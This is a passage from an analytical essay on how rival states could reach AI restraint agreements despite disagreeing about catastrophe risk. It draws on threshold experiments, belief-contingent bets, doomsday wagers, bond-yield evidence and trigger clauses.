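Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested Barrett's distinction directly in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Groups cooperated well when the size of the loss was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain.

Their 2014 experiment used the chip game to test at what point cooperation collapses. The players were 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, with ten groups of ten playing each version. Players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution before making their real decisions, but neither was binding.

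| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, as the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 to 20 chips. When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When it was 100 to 200, only one group had any chance of avoiding it, and that chance was 7%. Players made pledges in every version of the game but kept far fewer of them when the threshold was very uncertain, a result that is especially relevant to diplomacy.

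Each group played the real game only once and faced the same uncertainty throughout. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) instead let groups receive better information halfway through. The 240 participants, recruited at the University of Western Australia, played in groups of six, with ten groups in each version. The game was much like Milinski's. Each player had $40, there were ten rounds, and players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold. Players exchanged proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

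| Threshold that players were told | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.40 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109.40 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124.20 | 61% |

The less precise warning had almost no effect. The more precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the improvement from 42% to 61% could be due to chance, because there were only ten groups per version. Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety. Most aimed for about $120, although another $2 from each player would have removed the remaining risk.

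People were also much more cooperative than self-interest predicts. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that purely selfish players would contribute about $11 per group when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, but the actual average was $101. Dannenberg and colleagues (2015) had found almost the same pattern in an earlier version of the game. Their groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold and had about a 42% chance of succeeding when they knew only the range. They also tested ambiguity, in which players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was, and cooperation fell most in that case. Governments negotiating over AI are closer to that situation because they have no agreed odds.

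These experiments give good evidence that vague thresholds weaken cooperation, since different researchers found the effect with different rules. But we can't infer much from them about how often governments would fail to cooperate, because the players risked small sums, usually had no voters or companies to satisfy, and couldn't punish anyone who broke a promise.

### Whether AI has a known threshold

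A treaty can set a numerical limit, such as the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, but nobody has shown that AI becomes uncontrollable at that limit or any other. A state that slightly exceeded the limit would violate the treaty but have no particular reason to expect disaster. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so even a correct limit could become too loose.

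Suppose, for illustration, that humans would lose control once a training run passed some unknown size between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and that this threshold is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten. Within that range, making the largest run 10% bigger adds about one percentage point to the risk. If catastrophe is worth −9 to a state, as in the earlier examples, the expected harm to that state from the increase is about 0.09. If everyone knew that the threshold lay within that increase, the expected harm would be 9.

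If the step is worth 0.15 to a state, that state will take it, even though the expected harm to two rivals together is about 0.19. Its rival can reason the same way. After two dozen such steps, the largest run is about ten times bigger and the risk has risen by 25 percentage points, though no single step looked reckless to the state that took it.

Early warnings might narrow the range, but Barrett points out that they tend to appear only close to the threshold, when stopping in time is expensive. They can also be false alarms, or fail to appear. The warnings in the laboratory were accurate and nobody had reason to doubt them, whereas parties may dispute the result of a safety test.

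Alarm about an uncertain threshold may still increase cooperation. Hurlstone and colleagues cite other work by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing none. But Barrett advises finding measures that don't depend on fear of a natural threshold. Governments can create a penalty themselves, as they did with trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An AI agreement could cut off chip supplies to any state that exceeded its limit. The penalty would then begin at a known point, even if the point at which AI becomes dangerous remained uncertain, provided the other members could detect the violation and were willing to act.

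### Shared odds and rival beliefs

All these models and experiments give everyone the same information about the odds. In the treaty models, countries begin with the same expectations, though they may later discover that their interests differ. In the laboratory, the experimenters announced the chance of loss or the range of possible thresholds to the whole group, or withheld the odds from everyone. A worried state and a sceptical state negotiating over AI would each start with their own estimate of the odds.

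Finus and Pintassilgo acknowledge this limit and suggest studying whether scientific collaboration and political dialogue would help by bringing countries' views closer together. They also point to research on economic policy coordination between governments that believe in different models of the economy. Frankel and Rockett (1988) argued that such governments can end up worse off coordinating than acting separately. Ghosh and Masson (1991) thought this too pessimistic, because Frankel and Rockett judged decisions made under uncertainty against a model that only hindsight shows to be correct.

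The experiments described here don't settle whether resolving uncertainty before signing helps when parties disagree about the risk. A 2017 review led by Hurlstone considers differences in risk exposure, but people who face different risks may still agree on what those risks are. To test the disagreement between a worried and a sceptical state, an experiment would need to give members of the same group conflicting estimates of the same danger.

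Barrett and Dannenberg found that an uncertain loss does little harm to cooperation, but their players could all calculate the same average loss, so the finding doesn't cover parties who disagree about q. Suppose that in the chip game, missing a known threshold of 150 might cost each player €150, and players disagree about how likely that is. An equal share costs a player €5.25, after counting the small return on each chip. Someone who puts the chance of the loss at 20% expects to lose €30 by missing the threshold, and will contribute if the others do. Someone who puts it at 2% expects to lose €3, and won't. A known threshold worked well when players agreed on the odds, but it would not persuade this sceptic to contribute an equal share.

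In the chip game, the other nine players could still save the group by buying 17 chips each, but states can't make up for another state's recklessness by restraining their own AI development.

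## Contracts that pay according to whose forecast is right

Two parties who disagree about the odds of an event can bet on it, and each can expect to profit. A belief-contingent contract uses this by making its terms depend on a later event to which the parties give different probabilities.

The two states that were tempted to delay signing because of a safety test disagree about its likely result. The worried state thinks the leading systems have a 60% chance of failing, and the sceptical state thinks the chance is 10%. The sceptical state could promise to pay 100 if the systems fail, and the worried state could promise to pay 40 if they pass.

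| | Worried state | Sceptical state |
|---|---|---|
| Its forecast of a failure | 60% | 10% |
| After a failure | +100 | −100 |
| After a pass | −40 | +40 |
| Expected gain, by its own forecast | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 40 = +44 | 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = +26 |

The two expected gains add up to 70, which is the gap between the forecasts (0.5) multiplied by the combined stakes (140). The bet creates no wealth, since one state pays the other. The bet would be fair if the chance of failure were two in seven, or about 29%. Both states therefore want it as long as one forecast is above that figure and the other is below.

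A bet also makes misstating a forecast expensive. If the sceptical state claimed 10% but privately believed 40%, it would expect to lose 16. Its willingness to accept the bet is therefore better evidence of its beliefs than any public statement by its president.

### Adding the bet to a restraint agreement

In the earlier bargaining example, the stronger, sceptical state valued a race at 0.212 and an unpaid pause at 0, so it wanted a side payment of more than 0.212 to pause. If 100 in the bet equals 1 in that example, the sceptical state expects to gain 0.26 from the bet, which is enough to make it prefer the pause to the race. The worried state expects to gain 0.44 from the same bet, in addition to getting the pause.

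In a simpler version, the worried state promises a bonus of 0.24, paid only if the systems pass. The sceptical state values this promise at 0.216, but the worried state expects to pay only 0.096, less than half the lowest fixed payment that would work.

Bets can also help when both states expect to win the race. In one such pair, the first state gave itself a 60% chance of winning and wanted 0.016 of the value of winning in return for pausing. The second gave itself a 70% chance and wanted 0.212. No fixed payment between them could satisfy both, because both wanted to be paid. A bet can, because each state expects to gain from it. If their forecasts of some event differ by 50 percentage points, combined stakes of about 0.46 are enough. If the forecasts differ by only 10 points, the stakes have to be about 2.3, more than twice the value of winning the race.

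### How much to stake, and when to sign

In 1968, the economist Robert Wilson worked out how the members of a group should share a risky payoff when they disagree about the odds. In an efficient division, for each possible outcome, a member's probability for it, multiplied by how much they would value one more unit of money in that outcome and by a fixed weight for that member, is the same for everyone. Otherwise, the members could all gain by trading money in one outcome for money in another.

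Suppose two equally weighted states have 100 to share, and each values every doubling of its money equally. Wilson's rule divides the money in proportion to the probabilities they gave the outcome that occurs. After a failure, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.1, so the worried state gets 86 and the sceptical state 14. After a pass, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.9, so the worried state gets 31 and the sceptical state 69. The worried state values this arrangement as much as a guaranteed 57, and the sceptical state as much as a guaranteed 59, whereas an even split would give each 50. Because both dislike risk, each still gets some money if the outcome it thought less likely occurs.

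Contingent terms can also remove the reason to wait for the test. In the earlier example, the worried state expected to get 0.7 of the gains from a treaty signed after a failure and 0.3 after a pass. The states could write those shares into a treaty today. Each would then expect the same share as it would from waiting, without losing two years of the treaty's benefits.

*Bargaining over Risky Assets* (Yildiz 2002) proves a more general version. Two people own assets with uncertain returns, and news about the returns arrives while they bargain. If they can sign any contract that shares risk or bets on events they disagree about, immediate agreement is always an equilibrium, and usually the only one. Yildiz concludes that earlier theories in which excessive optimism causes delay implicitly assumed that the parties couldn't bet.

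In one of the paper's examples, two owners are each certain that the next piece of news will favour his own asset. If they can trade only shares in the assets, the best deal today is worth 4 to each of them, while waiting is worth 4 to one and about 4.24 to the other, so they wait. If they can also agree that whoever is right about the news gets both assets, the deal is worth 4.5 to each and they sign at once.

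The result requires contracts that cover everything the parties disagree about and that both will honour. A treaty could name a few tests, but the two governments may also disagree about how quickly AI will improve, who is ahead and whether the tests mean anything. Any disagreement the contract leaves out can give them a reason to wait.

### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Wilson's rule has a counterpart for parties that share control of decisions over time. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations that might build one powerful AI system to serve them both instead of racing to build one each. They have different goals and different beliefs about how the world works. A theorem of Harsanyi's shows that if their beliefs were the same, an efficient system would maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. (Efficient here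 means that no other policy would be better for one nation, by its own estimate, without being worse for the other.) Critch proves that when beliefs differ, the weights must shift over time towards the nation that better predicted what the system observes.

The proof is short. An efficient policy maximises w₁ times the first party's expected utility plus w₂ times the second's, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. Now divide this total according to what the system might observe. The part that belongs to an observation o is

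w₁ × P₁(o) × (party 1's expected utility after o) + w₂ × P₂(o) × (party 2's expected utility after o).

The system's action after seeing o affects only this part, so the system must choose the action that maximizes this part. In effect, this multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to o.

Suppose the worried and sceptical states start with equal weights and put the chance of a failed safety test at 60% and 10%. After a failure, their weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.1, which gives the worried state 86% of the influence. After a pass, it would have 31%. If the states respond to a failure by raising their forecasts for the next test to 70% and 30%, a second failure would increase the worried state's share to 93%, or to 98% if the sceptical state had stayed at 10%. A joint body that set the limit on training runs could use the same rule to decide whose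 wishes to follow.

If the weights are fixed instead, at least one party can be worse off by its own estimate. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27, compared with 20 if it splits the cake. No robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected value of 27.

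*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a small simulation of such a system, in which an agent crossed a grid towards one of two goals. The first party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The second party wanted goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves went astray. When the first party was right, the agent started towards goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row, a run about six times as likely if moves always succeed as if a fifth go astray. When the second party was right, the agent's first move went astray. The first party had treated that as impossible, so its weight in the agent's decisions fell to zero. A government that insisted a failed safety test was impossible would likewise risk losing all its weight if a test failed.

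In the simulation, the second party's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned towards goal 1, and Desai and colleagues warn that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The theorem assumes that the parties stay in the agreement and know each other's beliefs, and it doesn't specify what weights they should start with. Critch notes that ignoring one party completely counts as efficient, though no nation would sign such a deal, and that parties may misstate their beliefs to get better terms.

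### Why a common prior would rule out the bet

If the two states had a common prior and reasoned perfectly, neither would want to bet on the test. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that private information alone can't make rational people with a common prior trade if their starting position is already efficient, a result known as the no-trade theorem. Such people can still trade to insure themselves or because they want different things.

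The reasoning resembles Aumann's. Suppose it is common knowledge that both states want the bet, and consider all the situations in which that is true. With a common prior, each state's average gain over those situations must be positive. But whatever one state gains the other loses, so the two averages add up to zero and can't both be positive.

A sceptical state should therefore ask why its rival is keen to bet. If the offer led it to raise its forecast of a failure from 10% to 30%, it would expect to lose 2 and would withdraw. Negotiators should exchange their evidence before they settle the stakes, because some of the apparent gains may come from one side knowing something the other doesn't. If both still want to bet after that, their priors probably differ, or one of them is reasoning badly.

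### Whether the gains are real

The worried state expects to gain 44 and the sceptical state expects to gain 26, but no single probability of failure makes both expectations correct. Economists usually accept that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that this doesn't follow when people want the same thing for incompatible reasons, so this sort of agreement doesn't prove that a deal is good. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

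Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, illustrate the problem with a story in which Wilson and another economist, Joseph Stiglitz, argued about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz put the chance at 90% and Wilson at 10%, so they bet $100. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner had to replace it for $50. Each expected to come out $35 ahead, but together they would be $50 poorer whoever was right.

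Brunnermeier and colleagues propose judging a deal by every belief between those of the parties. One version of their test adds up everyone's expected payoffs under each such belief and rejects the deal if the total is always lower than it would be without the deal. The test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) instead requires each party to prefer the deal by its own beliefs. There must also be at least one belief that, if they all held it, would lead them all to prefer the deal. A bet on the price of oil fails this second test, but an investment in a start-up can pass even if the founder gives it a 90% chance of success and the investor only 30%, because both would still want the deal if they shared the founder's estimate.

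The bet on the safety test fails the standard of Gilboa and colleagues because, at any shared probability of failure, one state's expected gain is the other's expected loss. It also fails the standard of Brunnermeier and colleagues if the test or the judge costs anything.

But the states would sign the bet as part of a deal to pause, and the alternative to that deal is a race. If the sceptical state's beliefs are correct, it gets 0.26 instead of 0.212, while the worried state loses 0.26 on the bet but avoids a race worth −0.572 to it. If the worried state's beliefs are correct, the sceptical state loses 0.44 on the bet but avoids a race worth −1.48 to it. Both states are better off under either set of beliefs, so the combined deal passes the test of Gilboa and colleagues. It also passes the other test, provided that running the pause reduces the two states' combined payoff by less than 0.36.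 The reduction in risk is a real gain, and the bet is a way to get the sceptical state to accept the pause.

This defence is weaker when restraint is expensive. Suppose the pause costs each state 0.5, and they triple the stakes to compensate. The sceptical state expects to win 0.78, which leaves it with a gain of 0.28. Yet by its own estimate, the two states together spend 1 to avoid a race that would cost them only 0.36. It signs because it expects its winnings from its rival to exceed its cost of pausing. The deal still passes the test of Gilboa and colleagues, because both states would gain under some shared beliefs, such as a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of a failed test. Brunnermeier and colleagues' test can't rank the deal, because the pause is worthwhile under the worried state's beliefs and wasteful under the sceptical state's. They describe a similar case in which Wilson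 thinks the pillow is poisonous, so destroying it might benefit the public.

Neither test settles what governments should do. Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that somebody's beliefs are distorted, and set aside cases where people reasonably start from different priors. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people without precise probabilities, which probably describes most governments thinking about AI. The tests do support trying a fixed payment first, because if it would secure the same pause, a bet only adds risk and running costs.

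### Deals that don't need disagreement

Some contingent deals benefit both sides even if they agree about the odds. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes several that people could make only before they learn how advanced AI turns out. In the one most relevant to restraint, the United States and China agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. Without the deal, the winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, an even chance of winning is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so a guaranteed 5,000 is far better for both.

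This deal can also work when the countries disagree a lot about their chances. If they gave themselves a 60% and a 70% chance of winning, they would accept guarantees of about 250 and 630 units, which add up to far less than 10,000. Even if both were 90% sure of winning, each would accept about 4,000. Mutual optimism ruled out a fixed payment in the earlier example because those states valued gains and losses in proportion to their size. The countries in Forethought's example would accept one because they are much more afraid of ending up with almost nothing.

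A sharing agreement would support restraint by making victory less valuable. In the two-state model, a sceptical state with a q of 2% is tempted to break a joint pause when winning is worth 1. If sharing reduced the prize to less than about 0.18, and catastrophe was still worth −9, the state would no longer be tempted. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share, and Forethought concedes that a country confident of dominance would have a strong reason to break it. Forethought's suggestions include growing in step so that neither side pulls decisively ahead, agreements that expire, and a jointly built enforcement force controlled by AI, which nobody has tried.

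Forethought also describes deals between parties that value resources differently in different circumstances. A worried state might need money most after a failed test, to pay for defences. It could agree to pay its rival after a pass in return for payment after a failure, even if both made the same forecast. A third group of deals, which pay out according to the answers to moral questions, has little bearing on restraint.

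### What a workable contract needs

The parties must be able to observe the event they bet on, and both must still exist afterwards to settle the bet, so they can bet on the result of a safety test but not on extinction. The contract has to specify which systems to test, which tests to use, what counts as a failure, and what happens if nobody can run the tests. The parties could agree to cancel the bet if the result is unclear.

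The parties also need a judge they both trust. Forethought suggests using an AI model from a developer that both sides roughly trust and fixing the date and wording of the question in advance, but notes that the parties would then have to negotiate over the model and the wording. If the bet is about whether advanced AI is safe, a state worried about AI may not trust an AI model's verdict.

Payment is harder to guarantee from the sceptical state than from the worried one. The sceptical state would owe 1 after a failed test. If refusing to pay meant a return to racing, it would prefer to refuse unless the failure had raised its q above about 15%. The worried state would owe only 0.4 after a pass, and would rather pay than race at any q above zero. The sceptical state should therefore deposit its stake with a third party when it signs. A third party can hold money the state already has, but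 not wealth that AI has yet to create.

Finally, neither state should be able to influence the result except by making its systems safer. In the original bet, the result moves 140 from one state to the other, so a sceptical state that could reduce the chance of failure by 10 percentage points would gain 14 on average. It might do so by improving its systems, but also by training them to pass that particular test or by putting pressure on the testers. The worried state gains from a failure, so it could profit from sabotage. Independent testers, secret test questions and smaller stakes would all help. At these odds, though, the sceptical state won't be willing to pause if the combined stakes in the two-sided bet are below about 1.14 on the scale of the race. The bonus for a pass needs to be only 0.24, so it gives both states much less reason to cheat, and it doesn't require the sceptical state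 to pay anything.

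## Bets on an outcome nobody would survive

Two states can't settle an ordinary bet on extinction, because if the worried state won, it would have nobody to collect from and no use for the money. The sceptical state could promise any sum, because it would never have to pay.

The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay now and the worried party to pay back a larger sum later if the world survives. The economist Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), called this an "uninsurance policy" because, unlike insurance, it pays out only if things turn out fine.

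Suppose the two states keep their estimates of 20% and 2%, the repayment is 100, and neither minds waiting for money. The worried state expects to repay 80 on average, so it will accept any advance above 80. The sceptical state expects to get back 98, so it will advance anything below 98. At an advance of 89, each expects to gain 9. But the worried state has to spend the money before a catastrophe happens, or it will gain nothing from being right.

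### How interest turns the bet into a loan

Suppose repayment is ten years away and safe bonds earn 3% a year after inflation. The sceptical party could turn 74 into 100 by buying bonds, so it won't advance more than 74. Its estimate of the extinction risk doesn't affect that limit, because the bonds wouldn't pay out after extinction either.

If the worried party could also borrow from a bank at 5%, it could raise 61 by promising to repay 100 in ten years, so it would accept the bet only for an advance of more than 61. The two could settle on an advance between 61 and 74, provided the worried party wants to borrow. Neither limit depends on anyone's q. A high q may make a party want money early, but it is no reason to borrow from a sceptic rather than a bank. If the worried party has savings that earn 3%, it can spend those instead, and no advance will suit both sides.

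Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, once proposed a market in such contracts to forecast the apocalypse. He withdrew the idea after the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the market would only reproduce interest rates.

### The Caplan and Yudkowsky bet

Yudkowsky later made a bet of this kind himself, with the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers the danger fanciful. Caplan announced the bet and its full terms in January 2017 in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017). He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

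Without interest, a person who repays double breaks even at a 50% chance of never having to repay, so the odds would imply a 50% forecast. The table gives the q above which the bet would appeal to somebody in Yudkowsky's position, depending on how heavily they discount later money for reasons other than extinction.

| Yearly discount on later money | Break-even chance of extinction by 2030 |
|---|---|
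| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

Caplan described his wager with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his $100 without betting. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Yudkowsky required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning public bets. Neither man presented the odds as his own probability of doomsday.

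In 2026 Caplan made a second, similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who also expects AI to be fatal. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, says he paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here in January 2030. That is a return of at least 19% a year, compared with 5.5% on the first bet.

Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024. Another donor sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and Colbourn agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He said his main motive was to show he was serious, and the money would do much more good in 2024 than in 2027. Both are sensible reasons to accept poor odds, so the odds are weak evidence of what he believes.

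Credit risk also distorts the odds. Jones suggested that a borrower might have to repay $2 after twelve years for each $1 borrowed, or perhaps $4 without collateral. Taken at face value, these terms imply a 50% and a 75% chance of disaster, though the borrower could hold the same beliefs in both cases.

Caplan also says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they took their view seriously. That is a fair challenge to someone who thinks extinction within a few years is nearly certain, but it has much less force against someone whose q is 20%. A person who borrows 100 for ten years at 5% owes 163, and with a q of 20% their expected repayment is 130. Ignoring ordinary impatience, the loan is worth taking only if q is above about 39%.

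### When the bettors are states

A worried government can sell bonds, so it doesn't need a special contract. In early December, the United States was paying 2.95% above inflation to borrow for ten years (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). At that rate, a promise to repay 100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, raises about 75 today. A sceptical state that wants to bet on survival can buy these bonds on the open market, so it has no reason to offer more for a private promise.

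A private promise is also riskier. In the example without interest, the sceptical state will advance less than 80 if it thinks there is more than about an 18% chance that a surviving rival won't pay. The worried state could deposit the 100 with a third party as security, but that would lock up more money than it received, and it couldn't spend that money before the disaster it expects.

The ministers who spend the advance will probably have left office by the time the government has to repay it, so they might take the deal at almost any q. A government facing a hard election also has a reason to borrow that is unrelated to AI.

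The biggest weakness of a cash bet is that both states keep racing. In the earlier bargaining example, where winning was worth 1, the worried state valued a race at −2.12. If 100 in the bet equals 1 on that scale, an advance of 89 improves the worried state's position by 0.09. The sceptical state would lose a further 1 in an extinction, but with its q at 2%, its expected loss from a catastrophe rises by only 0.02. The worried state could spend the advance on safety research, much as Colbourn's advance went to PauseAI, but it could also fund that research through ordinary borrowing.

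### Advancing a pause instead of cash

A sceptical state could offer its worried rival something now that a bank loan couldn't provide, such as pausing its largest training runs for a year or admitting inspectors to its data centres. In return, the worried state might promise that in ten years, if the catastrophe hasn't happened, it will open its markets, drop its controls on chip exports or give up a share of its income from AI.

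Suppose a sceptical state would lose 90 by pausing for a year. It agrees to pause in return for concessions worth 100 later, which it values at 98, ignoring interest. The worried state puts the chance of extinction at 20%. If the pause didn't change that estimate, the worried state would expect to give up only 80, less than the 90 it would have to hand over today. If the pause cut the estimate to 10%, it would expect to give up 90. So the more the pause reduces the risk, the less the worried state gains by deferring its concessions. That would matter little to the worried state, which wanted the pause in order to survive.

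This saving applies only to concessions that a state can't turn into cash. If the worried state could borrow against its future AI income, it might as well borrow the money and pay up front.

The sceptical state would bear most of the risk of default, because it can't recover a lost year of development or take back what inspectors have learned. It could ask for a deposit, which makes more sense here than in the cash bet because the worried state wants a pause, not money to spend. But a deposit ties up resources that the worried state could otherwise use before a catastrophe, so it would gain little from delaying its concessions. Short instalments would limit both sides' losses, with perhaps one month of restraint or one round of inspections exchanged for each concession. But the worried state would then have to make its concessions sooner, and the two states' estimates of the chance of extinction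 differ very little over a few months.

### Interest rates as evidence of expected catastrophe

If ordinary bonds are already bets on survival, their prices might show what investors expect. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that anyone who expects AI to make everybody rich or kill everybody soon has less reason to save. If enough investors expected this, savings would be scarce and real interest rates high. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either investors didn't expect such AI for decades or markets were badly wrong. They later developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

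The usual formula, with a term added for extinction, is

r = ρ + γg + δ.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. A 20% chance of extinction over ten years is about 2.2% a year, and a 2% chance over ten years is about 0.2% a year. The formula implies that ten-year real rates would rise by about two percentage points if all investors moved from the sceptical state's view to the worried state's. Expected consumption growth of 30% a year would add 30 points if γ were 1.

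Halperin gave an update in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March. The 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thought this counted against confidently expecting 30% growth in the near future, but it couldn't settle whether growth might reach 5%.

Rates then rose further. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that American 30-year real yields were around 3% in August, near an 18-year high. Investors in that article blamed heavy borrowing by governments and by AI companies, which had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. In *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026), a JPMorgan strategist suggested that markets might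 be expecting faster productivity growth.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames public debt for higher long-term yields instead. When AI shares fell in early November, yields didn't fall with them, as they should have if AI had been pushing them up. This evidence covers only one week, and a surprisingly strong jobs report came out during it. Still, none of the three explanations for higher yields requires anyone to fear extinction.

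It is unclear whether expecting powerful AI raises interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that households' wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. Households therefore compete to save before the AI arrives, and interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% even if nobody fears extinction. But a second paper by Maresca, described by Blockworks, finds that automating most human work could push the safe rate close to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In a model like that, a low rate doesn't show that investors expect little from AI.

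The best direct test is also evidence against the simple formula. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under the formula, yields should have risen if faster progress had made investors expect either rapid growth or extinction.

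In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. "Extreme" covers both extinction and a world of unlimited plenty, since money would be worthless in either. They also consider explanations in which yields fall while expected growth rises, for example because AI enriches people who save a lot, but their data can't show which explanation is right. The size of the effect is uncertain because they had only 30 dates, although the pattern around the 17 releases held up in most of their checks.

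### Whether a treaty could rely on market prices

A market estimate of extinction risk would appeal to negotiators because neither government produces it. But Andrews and Farboodi point out that the chance of extinction cancels out of the price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date, since neither is worth anything if everyone is dead. Negotiators would have to rely on interest rates, which also depend on growth, impatience and the supply of bonds.

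These other influences are large. Halperin says long-term rates have risen by roughly 3.5 percentage points since the depths of the Covid recession, probably because of monetary policy. That is more than the two-point gap between the worried and sceptical states' estimates.

Governments can also influence bond yields. Suppose a treaty tightened its limits on AI whenever real yields rose. A state that wanted looser limits could lower yields by selling fewer long-term bonds or having its central bank buy some. The limits would also loosen if the treaty worked, because investors would expect less danger and perhaps slower growth, and yields would fall.

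Low interest rates have some use as an argument. By the formula, a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add 6.7 percentage points to the real rate, more than twice the ten-year yield in December 2026. A sceptical state could reasonably reply to such a forecast that investors don't seem to share it. The worried state could answer that investors may be wrong, and bond prices wouldn't settle whether they are.

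## Agreements that take effect when agreed evidence appears

Two governments that can't agree on the chance of catastrophe may still agree on what evidence would justify a pause. In a trigger agreement, they sign now, but the restrictions begin only if the agreed evidence, such as a failed safety test, appears.

Suppose each state would lose 1 from a pause, on the earlier scale where winning a race is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9. The sceptical state still puts the chance of a failed test at 10%, so it expects to lose only 0.1 on average from a pause that begins only after a failure. The worried state puts the chance at 60%, so it thinks the pause will probably happen. The clause works like a monetary bet, except that the worried state receives restraint instead of money.

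### When catastrophe comes before the trigger

The clause can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before the test result. The worried state puts q at 20%, so it expects to lose 1.8 in a race between equals. If a pause prevents all later catastrophes and the trigger always comes first, the clause averts that loss but adds a loss of 0.6 from pausing, for a net gain of 1.2. If half of all catastrophes come before the trigger, the clause averts a loss of only 0.9. The pause then begins in 50% of cases instead of 60%, because in the other 10% the catastrophe has already happened. The loss from pausing therefore falls to 0.5, and the net gain falls to 0.4.

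| Share of catastrophes that come before the trigger | Net gain to the worried state | Net gain to the sceptical state |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.20 | +0.08 |
| 25% | +0.80 | +0.04 |
| 50% | +0.40 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | −0.04 |
| 100% | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| Immediate pause, no trigger | +0.80 | −0.82 |

No side payment would persuade both states to accept an immediate pause, because the sceptical state would want at least 0.82 and the worried state would pay at most 0.80. Both would sign the trigger agreement without payment if the warning usually came in time. But the agreement is worth 0.16 less to the worried state for every additional ten percentage points of catastrophes that come before the warning. Once that share passes a quarter, the worried state would prefer an immediate pause to the trigger agreement. Above three-quarters, it would prefer even no agreement to the trigger agreement, because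 most of the resulting pauses would be false alarms.

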